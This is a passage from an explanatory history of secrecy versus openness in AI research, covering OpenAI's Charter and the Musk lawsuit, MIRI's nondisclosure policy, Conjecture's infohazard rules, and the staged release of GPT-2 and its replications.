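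At about the same time, competition with Google became a reason to question openness. In January 2018 Musk received an email about how far OpenAI was behind Google and forwarded it to Sutskever and Brockman. The writer argued that OpenAI might be "making things worse" by doing its research openly, because Google could immediately copy any advance and use it on a much larger scale. This reverses the usual race argument, because the weaker party's publishing helps the leader get further ahead. Musk called the writer "exactly right", though his own comments were about merging OpenAI with Tesla.

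So when OpenAI's leaders next described their policy in public, they could cite more than safety as a reason for sharing less. Sutskever had cited only safety in January 2016.

### The Charter and the capped-profit company

In an undated mission statement, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit". The statement probably dates from 2017, because it gives a staff of 60. In the long term, OpenAI expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Outsiders could at least have judged the company by asking whether it was withholding something for safety or for its own advantage.

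In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short list of principles for developing AGI. It was still publishing most of its research, but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Bostrom had favoured a similar division. OpenAI also promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. If rivals believed that promise, they would have less reason to fear one another's success.

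In April 2018, the Charter made Sutskever's private view OpenAI's public policy, two years after his email and well before OpenAI had a product to sell. After that, it is hard to argue that OpenAI was hiding its intention to publish less. But the Charter omits the earlier promise about private benefit. It also sets no threshold for withholding research and gives outsiders no way to check the reasons, so nearly any decision to withhold something would be consistent with it.

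OpenAI first withheld a language model, GPT-2, in February 2019 because of possible misuse. The next month it announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, inside the non-profit, according to a timeline it later published. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and anything above that belonged to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. In 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

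Under its new structure, OpenAI had investors from 2019 who stood to lose money if it gave its best work away. This makes the Charter's reasons harder to test, though it doesn't show that they were false.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, complaining in his filing that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

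The jury answered only questions about the deadline, according to The Decoder (2026), so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to share its technology.

| Point about openness | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding charter required it to open-source its technology, and it failed to | Musk's lawyer, in closing | Allegation, undecided |
| There is no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything | OpenAI's lawyer, in opening | Argument, undecided |
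| The founders discussed withholding some work before and soon after the launch | Their own emails | Documented |
| Musk sued too late | The jury and the judge | Finding |

The argument by OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), fits the emails, in which nobody promises Musk that OpenAI will publish everything. The argument by Musk's lawyer is harder to assess. The certificate of incorporation mentions open-sourcing, but the words "seek to" and "when applicable" give OpenAI a lot of discretion. A court might still have decided that OpenAI exceeded that discretion by sharing almost nothing of its leading models.

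Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), still described the case as one he had lost. Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI, accusing it of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the AI chatbot market. That case goes before a Texas jury in March 2027, but it won't settle what OpenAI owed the public in 2015.

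Savitt also questioned Musk about the "Yup" email. He asked whether xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model, Grok. "No, but it will," Musk replied, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The answer weakens Musk's credibility as an advocate of open AI, but OpenAI's obligations don't depend on whether he would have kept them.

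## MIRI keeps its research private, 2018–2024

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said only that it expected to publish less in future. That November MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, made secrecy the default for its research. Commercial motives do little to explain this decision, because MIRI was a charity funded by donations and had no product to protect. It even expected secrecy to make fundraising harder. Its reasons for secrecy in 2000 had been practical, but this time they included safety.

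### The policy of November 2018

In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights little by little to reduce its errors. The resulting model can work very well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted to find a different foundation for AI, as widely useful as gradient descent but understandable from the start.

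MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most results would stay inside the organisation "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Staff would usually release a result only if they expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. Most research groups do the opposite and publish unless they have a reason not to.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings. It quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences.

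### When safety research might speed up AI

Soares called MIRI's work "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in ways that a student can now avoid, because later mathematicians worked out clearer concepts. MIRI hoped to clarify ideas such as "optimisation" in the same way. But clearer concepts might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Soares used two comparisons from mathematics to explain the difference.

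One was interval arithmetic. An ordinary program might give the square root of 2 as 1.414, which is slightly wrong. A program that uses interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper limit, such as 1.414 and 1.415, and guarantees that the true answer lies between them. Working out how to do this takes careful thought about rounding errors, but it doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, they would make AI more reliable without making it more capable, and Soares thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

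His other comparison was probability theory. It can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, and a programmer can build software that does so without thinking much about probability. But it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to understand their methods. Soares was much less sure that MIRI should publish discoveries like this, because they could help anyone build powerful AI, including people who took no precautions.

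Nobody can easily tell in advance which kind of discovery they have made. The mathematicians who studied games of chance in the 1650s couldn't have foreseen image recognition. Soares concluded that MIRI should be slow to release its results, and that the delays might have to be very long.

He accepted that this mattered less if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already close to producing AGI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence how anyone built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

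This is nearly the reverse of Sutskever's advice to share freely at first and close as AGI gets nearer. For basic theory, publishing early gives other people longer to find dangerous uses. Bostrom had argued that most early work would spread anyway. That is a good argument about popular research, but a weaker one about MIRI's, which few others were pursuing. AI has since advanced very quickly through deep learning, so MIRI's alternative was probably less likely to speed it up than Soares feared.

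### Thinking in private

Soares also believed that the prospect of publishing hindered good research. He and his colleagues knew that an insight about alignment might help somebody build dangerous AI, and they tended to flinch away from ideas whose risks they hadn't yet considered. If they agreed beforehand to share nothing, they could have the idea first and judge its safety later. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed research rooms, and researchers reported that they could think more freely in them.

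This benefit is plausible, but those reports describe how the work felt, and Soares did not compare what people produced. Retreats may also feel productive for other reasons. MIRI (2020) later wrote that much of the energy of small research retreats presumably came from their novelty and fixed length.

Soares thought outsiders would lose little in the meantime. Michael Faraday recorded his ideas about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. Soares thought MIRI's ideas were still at the stage of Faraday's notes, and that explaining them took time away from improving them. Machine-learning researchers had no practical use for logical induction, MIRI's published theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements.

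This argument is in some tension with the fear of speeding up AI. If outsiders could do so little with the ideas, it is hard to see why publishing them would be dangerous. Soares could answer that an idea with no use today may have one in ten years, but safety researchers outside MIRI might also need those ten years to build on it. Soares acknowledged that a late release would leave them less time, and that they might waste effort rediscovering what MIRI already knew.

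### The costs Soares expected

Soares listed five ways in which the policy would make MIRI's work harder:

- **Hiring:** MIRI would have fewer chances to attract researchers and try working with them.
- **Outside progress:** Other safety researchers would advance more slowly without MIRI's insights.
- **Feedback:** Visitors and researchers elsewhere could offer less useful criticism.
- **Funding:** Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
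- **Overhead:** Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

He planned to offset some of the hiring problem and wasn't very worried about slowing outsiders down. He expected MIRI to face the other drawbacks of secrecy more or less in full. Those drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 it had more money and thought outreach was a job for others, so it could accept them.

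That is hard to reconcile with a financial motive. A charity can have other selfish reasons for secrecy, such as avoiding criticism of its work. Soares counted it as an advantage that researchers wouldn't feel pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.

The fear about funding proved largely unfounded, at least at first. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

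### Secrecy as a requirement for a trustworthy project

MIRI's leaders thought that anyone building AGI would need to keep secrets. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) sets out what Yudkowsky would require of a project before he considered it good enough to join. He wrote it in November 2017, a year before MIRI announced its policy, and MIRI released it in May 2022.

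| Requirement | What Yudkowsky considered adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Strong security | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders explicitly commit to preserving human values and rights |
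| Alignment mindset | The technical leader can devise new safety measures and has the authority to use them |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Yudkowsky also described weaker levels of research closure. At the lowest level, staff can withhold a discovery, but doing so is personally difficult because a colleague always objects that someone else will publish a similar idea within six months. At the next level, some of the staff work in a closed group with the leadership's approval.

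Yudkowsky wanted strict secrecy because he expected the first team to build AGI to need at least a year before it could safely use the system to prevent others from destroying the world. During that year, anyone who obtained the code could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and cause a catastrophe. Even if only the main ideas leaked, a careless group might need just a tenth of the labour to build a dangerous AGI. Someone who expects many AIs of similar strength to restrain one another, as Tyler did, has much less reason to accept the need for strict secrecy.

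The document also shows how much Yudkowsky's views had changed since 2000. Back then he feared that a frightened board would refuse to run the AI, and open code would have let the engineers take it elsewhere. By 2017 he wanted engineers to have a way to erase the disks if the board suddenly tried to open-source the AI, and he wanted a board that wouldn't object to this. He blamed Musk for starting "an openness fad and an arms race" just as DeepMind was trying to build a safe lead. He thought no existing project met his requirements.

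Secrecy makes the other requirements harder for outsiders to check. Yudkowsky believed that people with only ordinary caution couldn't recognise the deeper caution he thought alignment needed. He wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares to supply it, though he didn't rule out Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Outsiders would have to rely on the judgement of a few people whose work they couldn't read.

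### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, published an internal policy on information hazards that dealt with some of these problems in more detail. The policy covers only information that could speed up progress towards AGI. It classes projects as secret (staff may discuss them only with named people), private (staff may discuss them with certain groups) or public. The policy says that any new technical project that might conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret.

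Conjecture limited access even among its own staff because more people means more chances of a leak. If each of 30 people has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. At 95 percent each it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent to 4 percent. (This assumes that people leak independently, whereas a good or bad office culture would affect everyone at once.)

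The policy also treats it as a hazard to reveal Conjecture's interest in an already published technique for training AI faster, since this would draw attention to the technique. Anyone who deliberately leaks, including senior leaders, loses their job. Making a private project public requires the agreement of everyone working on it and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whereas MIRI's announcement described no such outside check.

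Conjecture published the rules partly so that others could hold it to them, though outsiders still can't see whether staff classify projects correctly. Its motives are harder to separate than MIRI's. A method for training AI faster may be dangerous to publish, but any AI company would also want to keep it from competitors.

### Accounts from former staff

Secrecy was already common at MIRI before the 2018 announcement. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many of her colleagues were working on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that taught reasoning skills.)

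According to Taylor, researchers weren't supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because someone might have to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, saying that discussing it would make AGI come sooner.

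In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor argued that the secrecy rules hid the information anyone would need to judge whether they were necessary. This is a problem for employees as well as the public, because a researcher who thinks a rule is excessive can't easily make the case without knowing what it protects.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some of their conversations. His example concerned his own tentative idea of how humanity might use AGI, not the rule against asking colleagues about their work. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher whose work MIRI had supported, said the internal secrecy concerned her more than anything else in Taylor's account. She thought keeping some secrets from some employees might be reasonable, but the rules Taylor described seemed very extreme to her.

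Military and intelligence organisations also restrict what colleagues may tell each other, but Conjecture managed with a milder rule, which let staff say they were working on a secret project but nothing more. MIRI's rule, as Taylor described it, hid little beyond who had a secret project and made ordinary conversation between researchers much harder.

Taylor also thought that MIRI's secrecy had contributed to a mental-health crisis she had in 2017. Scott Alexander disputed her account of what caused the crisis. Conjecture acknowledges in its policy that keeping secrets can take an emotional toll and that stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak, which supports a more modest version of her concern.

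### The private programme fails

In December 2020 MIRI announced that its main private programme had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Progress had been too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million that year, but this covered the whole organisation, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

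Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory behind the work. Secrecy might have contributed to poor execution by keeping useful critics away. But ambitious open research often fails too, and MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals others had published. It's impossible to know whether secrecy made the difference without seeing how the same programme would have fared in the open.

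The announcement also gave no technical account of what MIRI had tried, so other researchers couldn't tell which approaches to avoid or whether they could fix what had gone wrong. Most of MIRI's other research also stayed private, with the same result. MIRI published some work that year but said it was unrepresentative of the whole.

A small team that Soares mentored at MIRI in 2022 and 2023 provides better evidence about the downsides of secrecy. One member, Thomas Kwa, described the team in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023). Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought the ideas were too close to insights that could make AI more capable. Members needed his approval to share any idea he had given them, but could decide for themselves whether to share their own.

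In practice the two were hard to separate, since the project's purpose was to learn Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing anything, the team would have had to work out which parts came from him, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. When they eventually talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares had predicted this loss of feedback in 2018.

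Kwa thought the team had been too cautious. He thought it was unlikely to make a sudden breakthrough and so could have worked publicly until it began to get impressive results, then gone private. That would be safe only if the early results didn't already reveal the dangerous idea, and Soares had worried that they might.

Kwa's teammates didn't all share his view. Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett was somewhere in between, and thought the team had lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. Besides the secrecy, Kwa blamed the team's inexperience and difficulty communicating with Soares.

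Outsiders can't tell from this record whether MIRI withheld anything dangerous. A programme can fail to make AI safe and still find a way to make it more powerful. Kwa guessed that his own team's ideas probably weren't very hazardous, because the team was stuck, but he couldn't speak for the earlier programme. AI advanced rapidly without MIRI's private results, so developers didn't need them, though the results might have sped up progress further. Clark had hoped the AI community would learn something from the policy, but MIRI's secrecy hid the evidence about whether the withheld research was dangerous.

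By early 2024 MIRI was putting policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and it had begun explaining its views to as wide an audience as possible. In 2018, by contrast, Soares had said that MIRI wasn't trying to influence even other AI researchers. The new approach didn't require MIRI to publish its technical work, but it made MIRI more open about its forecasts. Taylor said people had discouraged her from writing the blog post about when AGI would arrive. In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI, and it published the median answer, nine years.

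## GPT-2, GPT-3 and withholding to prevent misuse, 2019–2020

Three months after MIRI announced its secrecy policy, OpenAI withheld a finished AI model called GPT-2. Unlike MIRI, OpenAI announced what it had built and which harms it feared. Other people then built and released similar models, so we can compare those fears with what happened.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a few lines typed by a user, sometimes coherently for a page or more. In one sample, it extended a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and made up a Bolivian biologist to explain them. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires under water. On familiar subjects like Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

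OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) warned that people might use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions and withheld the weights of the other three, along with the training data and training code.

| Number of weights | Public release |
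|---|---|
| 124 million | 14 February 2019 |
| 355 million | May 2019 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 |

OpenAI hadn't planned this schedule in February, when it said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began calling the policy a staged release and offered the larger versions to selected outside researchers. Before each step, it considered how easily people could produce coherent text with the next version, how soon others would build something similar, and whether anyone was misusing the versions it had already released.

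Toby Shevlane, then a doctoral student at Oxford, interviewed 42 people in AI research about this and later decisions. He reports in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that OpenAI's staff spent part of 2018 trying out the model. A senior employee, whom he calls Cameron, remembered people telling him not to release it before that year's American midterm elections. Around the new year, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about the British prime minister, Theresa May. He sent samples to colleagues, and many of them became more worried.

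OpenAI also wanted to set an example. Cameron thought that AI researchers would need to be much more careful within about five years, and that they wouldn't be ready unless they started practising while such caution still looked like a joke. Google had just published a blog post that listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model. OpenAI wanted to draw attention to the dangers before someone else released such a model in the usual way.

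The policy therefore had two aims, to prevent misuse of GPT-2 and to get researchers used to withholding their work, and it could achieve one without the other.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed the model's writing. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of readers in one group found the model's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. But a person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist presumably would, so the 72 percent figure doesn't apply to articles the model wrote without that selection.

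In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But comparing each version only with the one before it can obscure the total increase, and the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version released in May. The scores also measure how believable a text seems, while harm also depends on whether anyone reads it.

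Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which has a centre on terrorism, tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 to write propaganda. They trained the model further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it then produced propaganda for each ideology. This showed that such misuse was possible, but gave no evidence that any extremists wanted to attempt it.

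OpenAI hoped that software could recognise machine-written text. Its detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but a detector with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them written by machines, and a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, the detector would wrongly flag 990 posts a day on the same website.

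By November, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

### Researchers object

Some researchers approved of the decision and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Lowe (2019), a former OpenAI intern, addressed the accusation that OpenAI was trying to generate hype in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. Shevlane thought the suspicion was almost unavoidable, because a lab that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is a breakthrough, and academics already felt that company labs took too much of the credit for shared progress.

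Many researchers didn't think GPT-2 was a breakthrough. One noted that it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points and joked, "So it's dangerous now." The researcher had a fair point, because AI usually advances in small steps and it is hard to say which one makes a model too dangerous to release. But small steps add up, and if the small size of each step were always a reason to release the next model, nobody would ever have grounds to withhold one.

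A more practical complaint was that OpenAI had shut out the people best placed to study the model. Journalists tried it before most scientists could, and by August OpenAI had only four research partners. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington said the access OpenAI offered his group was too limited for their research. So the group spent about two months building its own model, Grover, trained specifically to write fake news. In their tests, people found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda.

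Zellers told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers would then have no defence when somebody hostile built a better one. His group also made a detector from Grover, which he considered a good enough defence for the time being. He initially gave the largest version of Grover only to researchers who emailed him, after searching for their names on Google. OpenAI's restrictions had therefore led to a second, more specialised fake-news generator with looser security.

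*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed widening access without releasing a model to everyone, by having a neutral board choose who tests it early. Testers chosen by the developer may worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering.

Commentators also made thoughtful arguments for and against releasing GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, though its author didn't claim to know the right answer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold it, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

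OpenAI addressed the objection that others could copy GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give everyone time to discuss what to do about such systems. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

The argument about setting an example persuaded at least one person. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. OpenAI's Jack Clark called him and described how propagandists might use it, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing it. He changed his mind immediately when a researcher at MIRI told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important for AI developers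 to learn to let one another take time over safety before they built something much more dangerous.

Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was much weaker than the original. In *Addendum*, he admitted several mistakes in testing it, including letting some test material mix with the training data.

### Two students release a copy

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen put their own replication of the full-sized model online. They were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling. They adapted Grover's code and collected their own training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran.

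Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training their model cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Shevlane found that the whole project used about $500,000 of computing because the students trained ten models, the first of which turned out to be the best. Gokaslan thought that somebody willing to wait more than a month could train the model for under $10,000. Costs later fell much further, and by 2024 the smallest GPT-2 could be trained in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *28th May 2024*).

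The students argued that delaying a release makes sense only if the model is hard to copy, and they had just shown that this one wasn't. They also thought language models were the best tool for detecting text written by language models, so researchers needed one to work with. And they wanted others to be able to improve on their model.

The students' first argument is weaker than they thought, because far more people can download a model than can spend $50,000 or a month of skilled work training one. A government could certainly have trained its own GPT-2, but by posting the weights, the students removed an obstacle that would have stopped most small-time spammers.

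The students hadn't paid the $50,000 themselves. Google gave them free computing, as it had Leahy. Gokaslan thought this was because models like GPT-2 were for a while much easier to train on Google's own chips than on Nvidia's, and Google wanted researchers to publish work that showed this. Google's commercial interests thus helped to make the students' model open, though he said the Google team asked them to release it quietly.

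In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model called CTRL, which let users choose the style of the text. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, saying it was completing its plan so that others could learn from a full example of staged release. Cameron told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

Shevlane estimated that OpenAI's policy delayed the free availability of a model like the full GPT-2 by four to seven months. He also found that several organisations had followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face and AI21, two AI companies, held back their larger models, even though AI21 thought the fake-news risk was exaggerated. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion weights and published the code but not the weights. Cameron said Nvidia was trying to avoid bad publicity. The policy changed researchers' behaviour more than its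 critics had predicted, although companies complied more readily than universities did.

### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Much of the argument over GPT-2 relied on a comparison with computer security. People who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix, and then publish what they found. OpenAI used a term from that field, "responsible disclosure", for its policy. Zellers and the Brown students borrowed other ideas from computer security, such as the principle that defenders need to study an attack to stop it.

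Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison was a good one. They considered only whether publishing research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. They left out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, which might outweigh a loss of security.

Publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge but couldn't have obtained it otherwise. A well-funded intelligence agency may not need the help, and an amateur may not understand it. The people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into the zone depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea mainly helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and weights help people who couldn't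 have paid for the training.

Defenders also gain only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. Even then, somebody has to work on a defence, an effective one has to exist, and enough people have to adopt it.

Software flaws do well on all these counts. Programmers can often repair one within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret doesn't protect users for long.

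Locks are different because their flaws have to be fixed one building at a time. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths were furious with him, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing knowledge about nuclear weapons favors attackers even more, because knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

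Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often resembles the problem with locks, because it takes advantage of how people normally behave. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't change. Detection might help, but attackers can run a detector themselves and use only what gets past it. Grover's developers found that text selected this way was harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many examples of it.

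Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing software flaws does. They based this on general differences between the two fields and didn't measure how much misuse any publication had caused.

Their framework suggests that releasing GPT-2's weights helped small-scale attackers the most, since governments could train their own model or hire writers. Among defenders, a company like Facebook had plenty of AI researchers and could have trained its own copy. University researchers gained more, but they could mainly offer better detection, and the detectors weren't accurate enough to use alone. Warning the public to distrust what it reads is another defense, but it may lead people to stop believing true reports.

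So the release probably helped attackers slightly more than defenders, but that doesn't mean it did much damage. The framework compares the two sides' gains, and both are small if the model isn't very useful. A spammer who has to try several times to get one decent paragraph from GPT-2 may be better off copying an old message.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who want to publish something risky often argue that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore this argument and ask what rule they would want their whole field to follow. If every group expects another to publish, each has an excuse to publish first.

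A field can struggle to keep such a rule even when most of its members agree with it, because a single group can release a model without the others' consent. If each of 10 groups independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The LessWrong argument about shared AGI code uses the same arithmetic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

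The curse can arise even when every group wants what is best for the world and honestly estimates how dangerous a release would be. Some will estimate too high and some too low, and the group with the lowest estimate will go ahead, even if the average estimate was right. Bostrom and his co-authors suggested that a group inclined to go ahead should take the others' reluctance as a sign that it may be mistaken, and give some weight to their judgement.

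Leahy deferred to people who had thought about the problem for longer. Gokaslan and Cohen didn't discuss their release with OpenAI's policy team. They had emailed GPT-2's developers with technical questions, but nobody answered.

The GPT-2 groups weren't independent, however. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced the model, and companies like Hugging Face waited because OpenAI was waiting. This made an early release less likely than the formula implies. But once one group had released a full-sized model, the others had less reason to hold back, so one release could lead to several more.

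The unilateralist's curse applies only if releasing the model is a mistake. If GPT-2 was fairly harmless and researchers needed it, the students corrected an overcautious majority. Leaving each group free to release models lets one careless group do damage, but it also prevents a few cautious labs from deciding for everyone.

One way to reduce the danger is to have fewer groups that could release the model. In the example, going from ten groups to three lowers the chance of a release from 40 to 14 percent. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was so expensive to train that few others could copy it.

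### GPT-3 becomes a paid service

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took over 100 times as much computing to train. Users could get it to translate, correct grammar or answer trivia questions by describing the task and giving a few examples, without training it further.

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), instead of releasing the model in stages as it had with GPT-2. An API lets other people's software send text to a model on the owner's computers and receive a reply. It was OpenAI's first commercial product. OpenAI said that the income would help pay for its research, that the model was too expensive for most users to run themselves, and that the company could respond to misuse more easily than if it gave the model away.

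According to Shevlane, the service began around January 2020 as a tool that let more of OpenAI's staff experiment with its models. They soon realised it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron said that showing it could make money was good for the relationship.

Safety concerns seem to have influenced how OpenAI published the research. Cameron said that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months because of worries about AGI, even though another lab might have published first. OpenAI then tried to limit the attention the paper attracted by filling it with graphs and leaving out the usual blog post. But OpenAI also had a product to promote, and it probably would not have put the model on sale if it had cared only about not encouraging its rivals. In July the service's first users began posting demonstrations online, including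 some of GPT-3 writing working computer code, and GPT-3 became one of the most hyped AI systems ever.

Shevlane nonetheless thought the service was a better way to prevent misuse than staged release. OpenAI could only decide whether to publish each version of GPT-2, but with GPT-3 it could scan users' inputs and the model's outputs, check companies before they built products on the model, and ban one use while allowing others. It could also change rules that turned out to be wrong.

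Outside researchers could also study GPT-3 without OpenAI having to trust them with the weights. This was an improvement on the four partnerships of 2019, but only for experiments that the service allowed. Leahy wanted researchers to have access to the inside of the model, because he thought later versions could be very dangerous. He had decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, but he later helped lead an effort to build an open version of GPT-3.

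All of these controls depend on users being unable to get a comparable model elsewhere. Shevlane called the cost of training GPT-3 a "moat", and in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained it, he knew of no open model that matched it. The developer also has to keep the weights from leaking. Stability AI, which first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a service, lost control of the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

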